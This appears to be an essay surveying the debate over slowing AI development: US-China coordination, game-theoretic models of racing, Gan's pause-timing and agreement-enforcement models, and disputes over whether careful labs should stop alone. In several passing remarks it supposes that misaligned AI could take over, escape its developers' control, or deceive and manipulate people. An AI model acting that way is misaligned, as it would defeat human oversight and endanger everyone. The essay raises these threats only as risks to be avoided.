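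Her main example was China. Grace argued that if the United States would gladly restrain AI but cannot because China would go ahead, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, since it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree. She suggested explaining this to the relevant people in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied seemed much like the Americans she dealt with.

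This answers people who assume that only Americans can act, but it does not show that the Chinese government would want such a deal or trust an American promise. A survey of researchers provides little evidence of either. The difficulty was apparent in September 2026, when Amodei proposed global coordination but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Chinese official could reasonably have read it as an offer to slow down together while the United States stayed ahead.

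### The case against racing to AGI

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is the philosophical paper closest to Grace's argument. It addresses the view that a country should race because AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

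They then revise these payoffs in two steps. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Misaligned AI might take over, for example, or a country about to lose might start a war. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that reveals a dangerous model helps only if the developer is willing to hold the model back, and if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation.

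Next they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model, sabotage the data centers, or be close enough behind to defend itself. If AI improves itself very quickly, the leading country may also lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their revised numbers it is only no longer strictly dominant. Against a rival that holds back, a country gets a payoff of 3 whether or not it races. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse and sometimes does better, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. For their argument to work, mutual restraint must be worth more than racing alone. They argue that cooperation brings further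 benefits, which would make the game resemble Grace's middle case, in which each side should copy the other.

They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. A country that races may persuade others that they must race too, and holding back makes racing less likely. They also doubt that the United States and China were already in a race. As of 2025, governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between countries. This is good evidence against assuming that China is bound to race, but weaker evidence that competition can be ignored, since companies can race without much government help.

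### How long a lead lasts

A country that leads in AI might be able to slow down for a while even if its rival does not. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how long in a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it closes. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. In the simplest version, the follower catches up after

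ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Both numbers are inputs, which he took from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Fitting the model to them implies that about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

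Slowing down can also backfire. In Gan's model, a rule that caps the monthly risk from the leading country's AI lowers the chance that this country causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but if the follower keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower catches up and has dangerous systems of its own. The percentages are illustrative, but the mechanism gives some support to the worry about one country slowing alone. The result counts more against slowing at the wrong time than against slowing at all, since in the same model a 12-month halt by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers the overall risk from 80% to 29%.

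That large improvement depends on assuming that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes developing AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The winner might, for instance, use its AI to prevent disasters elsewhere. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% with this assumption and 79% without it.

### What an agreement would have to do

Gan also asks when two countries would keep an agreement to pause. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries need some way to detect cheating.

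If a country caught cheating gets only the race payoff of 1, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the pause is worth to that country. With Gan's costs, the agreement works only while a country has at least 6.9 months to discover a secret advance and respond.

The later in the pause a secret program begins, the less time it needs to catch the leader, because both countries keep adding computing power. It needs 12 months if it begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

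Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. They also depend on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In his example, a follower that cheats from the start of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader. The leader still reaches the final stage first after it restarts, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if only finishing first matters.

The more reliable lesson is the general one, that an agreement to halt AI research becomes harder to enforce as chips pile up. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would face this problem. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race and would pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers. Five years is much longer than the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Cheaper inspections would help, as would a limit on new computing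 power, because its growth shortens the time to respond.

### Whether the United States can slow down alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the 30 November sequel to his September essay, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation that would slow the most advanced AI without stopping it. One measure is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. With the right choices, he wrote, the risks can be "very small".

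Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He welcomed most of the measures but thought them far too weak. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. He estimated that the proposed waiting period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

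Lifland acknowledged that Amodei never explicitly says domestic measures are enough. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. But in his essay he puts much less weight on an agreement. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

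Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to align very powerful AI. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the United States' lead might provide much of that time, especially if export controls lengthen it. Lifland does not think a year or two is nearly enough for superintelligent AI, and if he is right, no American lead is long enough. Neither has a way to measure the time required. Amodei's plan is riskier if he is mistaken, because the United States could use up its lead before developers learn to align such AI, and it would have no agreement to fall back on.

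Lifland's own plan is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This is close to the best strategy in Grace's middle game, where each player should do what the other does. The plan's weakness is that somebody has to decide when negotiation has failed, and people who favor racing can always say it already has.

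The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. The hotline may build some trust, but it does not limit what either country develops.

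Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a permanent second place. A real limit would therefore have to offer it something better. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Such a threat makes racing worse for China, while the pause Lifland recommends makes it less likely that China would be holding back alone. Either could make restraint China's better choice, but they may be hard to combine, because Beijing could take the threat as proof that the United States means to win.

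## Whether to slow early, and whether to oppose the labs

Even people who think a slowdown is possible often expect it to be short. Grace cited Yudkowsky's view that powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. On this view, all the major labs holding back would gain only a little time. Grace doubted that a slowdown had to be so brief, since regulation and public distaste have often held things back for much longer, and she argued that even a year or two would be worth having.

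One reason was that useful work would continue. A year's delay would give safety researchers, policy experts and everyone else another year, or eight billion person-years in total, and only a tiny fraction of that has to go to something helpful. A government that won't cooperate this year might also do so the next, and public opinion can move very fast, as it did about covid in February 2020. A year might therefore be long enough for people to come around and allow a longer delay.

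Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a pause may have to last decades because some problems may take that long to solve. Treating AI systems well, for instance, may depend on understanding consciousness. A short delay does little for such problems unless it leads to a longer one.

### When a pause does the most good

Grace left open the possibility that it is safer to go fast for now. If developers build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress may be smoother, which would make it harder for one of them to leap far ahead and give everyone a more accurate idea of what AI can do. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised a related worry in the comments on her essay, that a pause could create an overhang of unused computing power and know-how, allowing a sudden jump when the pause ends.

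Grace also considered whether it would be better to slow down later. Developers can delay only so long before their rivals catch up, and safety research may achieve more when there are advanced systems to study. She found all these arguments plausible but thought they could "go either way", and she did not try to settle them.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose used the history of alignment research to argue against slowing early. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. Amodei made a similar point in September 2026. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, and studying them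 to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal more from current models.

This is a good objection to the part of Grace's case that concerns research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given researchers six more months with the models of 2023. Every later model would have arrived six months later, but researchers would have had no extra time to study it before the next one. The objection is weaker against her political reasons, because it takes years to pass laws or negotiate with China, however capable the models are. It partly applies to public opinion, which can change quickly but usually does so in response to evidence, and weak models provide less of it.

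Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when a pause would do the most good. The scenario starts with AI that can do all software engineering. Development at full speed takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Some of the danger comes from having a model in use and grows every month, and the rest comes from each advance to a stronger model.

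Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. At full speed, the cumulative hazard is about 1.39. Waiting adds 0.0282, but computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels, which cuts the hazard by 0.201. A later pause keeps a more dangerous model in use for the year, and a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

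In this calculation, the overhang makes the pause safer. That result depends on Gan's assumption that an advance is equally dangerous whether the lab makes it quickly or slowly. If hurried advances are much more dangerous, catching up after the pause could cancel or reverse the benefit, as people who worry about an overhang expect. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches the final stage.

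A lab with an overhang can choose not to speed up. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Shah's objection therefore supports deciding in advance how a pause will end more than it supports never pausing.

Timing matters more if safety research is useful. Gan infers how productive that research is from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then varies how much better the research gets as models improve and how much early knowledge becomes obsolete. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capabilities research budget to safety.

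| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 27% |

Waiting therefore lowers the risk only if stronger models are better to study and early findings also go out of date. Even then, the risk is just three points lower than with an immediate pause. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that both conditions held in 2023, when researchers could learn little and their findings would not have carried over. Gan's scenario can't show whether he was right, because it begins with AI far more capable than any that existed then. The scenario is more relevant to the decisions labs face now, and it supports pausing well before the last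 few months, when capabilities rise fastest.

### Whether pressure on the labs is a betrayal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quoted, expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail, because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected such attempts to do great harm by making AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Yudkowsky similarly worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs. Grace's friends sometimes put this in moral terms, saying that AI researchers were allies and that to campaign against their work would be to "defect".

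Grace answered that most AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI might do so. Someone who pushes for caution is therefore cooperating with them, at least on what matters most to both. She admitted that the situation would be more complicated if the researchers were confident their work was safe, but she asked how anyone responsible could be so sure of their own judgment when so many colleagues took the danger seriously.

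She then argued that nobody has a moral right to endanger the world, so demanding caution from the labs does not wrong them. She also thought the supposed cooperation was one-sided, since the safety community kept quiet about what it wanted while the labs built dangerous AI. The labs' greater power might explain this, she allowed, but then people should say "we might get punished", not "we shouldn't defect". She thought that if anything was defection, it was building a machine that will plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others build one.

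Safety advocates who call their own requests a betrayal could also do harm, by teaching AI researchers to see those requests as one. Grace compared this to describing every evening with friends as cheating on your partner, who may then start to feel hurt by something innocent. And even if it would be a betrayal for the safety community to campaign for slower AI, many other people have a stake in the outcome and owe the labs no loyalty.

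This answers the moral objection, but Byrnes was making a prediction. If opposition would make the labs stop listening to safety advocates or hiring them, that is a drawback whether or not the labs are entitled to respond that way. The prediction has not held up well so far. Years of public campaigning did not stop Amodei from calling for slower progress. But he attributes his change of mind to AI's recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face, so his change of mind does not show that pressure works.

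The value of the labs' goodwill depends partly on what a careful person can achieve inside a lab, and Grace was skeptical that they could achieve much. She argued that if superhuman AI will have bad values and act on them whoever builds it, the feelings of the person who turns it on hardly matter. She suspected that people overrate having someone with their own values in a job, though she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try". Her doubt is most justified if nobody knows how to align AI. If alignment is possible but takes patience and money, who is in charge could matter a great deal.

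Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had discussed the subject with Grace before she published, later reviewed the essay on the site. He thought it had probably been very influential, but complained that the campaigns to slow AI that followed often used arguments that would count against most technology. The essay's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the essay appeared and which made many people think about AI for the first time. Habryka's complaint is a fair one to put to Grace, because although she insisted that opposing one terrible technology does not make anyone a Luddite, she also welcomed public opposition that was vague about its reasons, as long as it slowed things down. Campaigners who win support that way may find it hard to explain later why AI is different from other technologies.

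### Whether careful labs should stop alone

The argument about the labs returned in the autumn of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October. Alexander then attacked a broader version of this advice, which he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in a LessWrong post, *Against SURA*. He defined SURA as the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a country that sees the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI even if China races on. He objected that its supporters had no plan in case the race continued.

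*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alexander's argument as a comparison between Plan A, which is any plan that aims at a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. In this summary, Alexander thinks that Plan A is the best option and that people should work for it, but that it will probably fail. He argues that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on having developers who care about alignment under Plan C, and that SURA would remove them.

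Under Plan C, careful companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, make one system as safe as they can, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. The companies save all the slowing they can do for the end, so the plan depends on recognizing the right moment, which could be difficult. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the last three months account for half the rise in capability and three quarters of the danger, and a company that paused a few weeks late would have lost much of its chance.

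Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposed that one leading lab announce a halt to its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If nobody followed, the lab would resume the research. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and then tighten the definition as others joined.

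Alexander could reply that labs should instead promise to pause if others do, which risks less. Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to get. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies seldom do. Irving's own plan has a milder form of the same problem, because the lab must eventually judge whether the others will follow. But it answers Alexander's main objection, since the careful lab keeps its people and can go back to competing. The lab does lose some of its lead, and how much that matters depends on how long it waits.

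Alexander must have been familiar with this complaint. In his satirical blog dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one character repeatedly proposes that the United States and China pause together, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well not happen and people need to prepare for that, but he denies that this settles what any one person should do. If every careful employee quit, Plan C would suffer, but a few departures might help both plans by alerting the public. He also thinks that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's argument is therefore better as a warning against emptying the careful labs than as advice to an employee wondering whether to resign. Such an employee has to weigh the good they do at the lab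 against the attention their departure would attract, and the balance is surely different for a safety researcher than for an engineer who makes models more capable.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argued that Plan C amounts in practice to what the most belligerent advocates of an AI race already want. Like those advocates, supporters of Plan C consider themselves the good side and conclude that they should build powerful AI before the bad side does. He reminded Alexander that Alexander had earlier praised methods, such as reasoned debate, that work better for people who are right. Racing is not such a method, since any company or country can justify it the same way.

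Alexander replied that he wanted a mutual pause first, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might not manage this, but if bargaining failed, he saw no sense in pressing the better side to surrender. He compared that to asking Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them.

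These analogies differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not threaten Ukraine, so it makes sense to keep fighting. But if a careful lab's AI is likely to escape its control, winning the race may be as bad as losing it. Alexander's analogies suit someone who thinks careful developers have a good chance of aligning superintelligent AI even in a hurry, and Pace's suit someone who thinks they have almost none. We can't tell from the analogies which view is right. Buterin's objection depends less on this question, because a company that wrongly believes it is careful will find Plan C just as persuasive as one that is careful.

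### What people now say openly

Grace, too, had become more definite since 2022. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (10 November 2026), she wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon was far more important than making sure not to stop AI too much. She argued that the costs of over-regulation, which worries people who think of themselves as sophisticated, are tiny compared with those of regulating too little, and that badly designed rules usually just slow things down.

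The comparison is convincing if the alternative is extinction and the rules slow dangerous work. But a law that burdened careful labs and left reckless ones alone would regulate both too much and too little, and Alexander fears something like that from SURA.

She also thought that if AI development stopped, there was little risk of it staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compared people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as good as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. Some of the technologies she listed in 2022 give reason for caution. Americans did not forget about nuclear power, but they largely stopped building reactors. AI development would probably resume sooner, because the profits that make it hard to stop would also make people eager to restart it. Even a stop of several decades would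 be a small sacrifice to avoid extinction, though not a small one for people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from AI.

Grace's third disagreement was about the public, which some of her acquaintances seemed to regard as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. She thought involving the public was not very dangerous, and she wanted to tell people how unchecked AI development could harm them. Byrnes had feared that such efforts would turn AI researchers against the safety community. By 2026, people around Grace apparently worried more that the public might listen and then demand the wrong thing.

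In 2022, Grace had to argue that slowing AI deserved any thought. Herd and cousin_it (2026) took for granted that both aims in their title, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, were attracting substantial money and effort. Alexander complained of a consensus in favor of SURA among rationalists and effective altruists, groups where Grace had found people unwilling to consider slowing AI. People in these groups now argue about who should stop first and whether they should do so alone.

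Dai complains that some people came to support a pause without publicly acknowledging their earlier mistakes, which makes others more likely to repeat them. Amodei has explained why he changed his mind, but he maintains that he was right in 2023 to see little point in slowing down, and that the models have changed since then.
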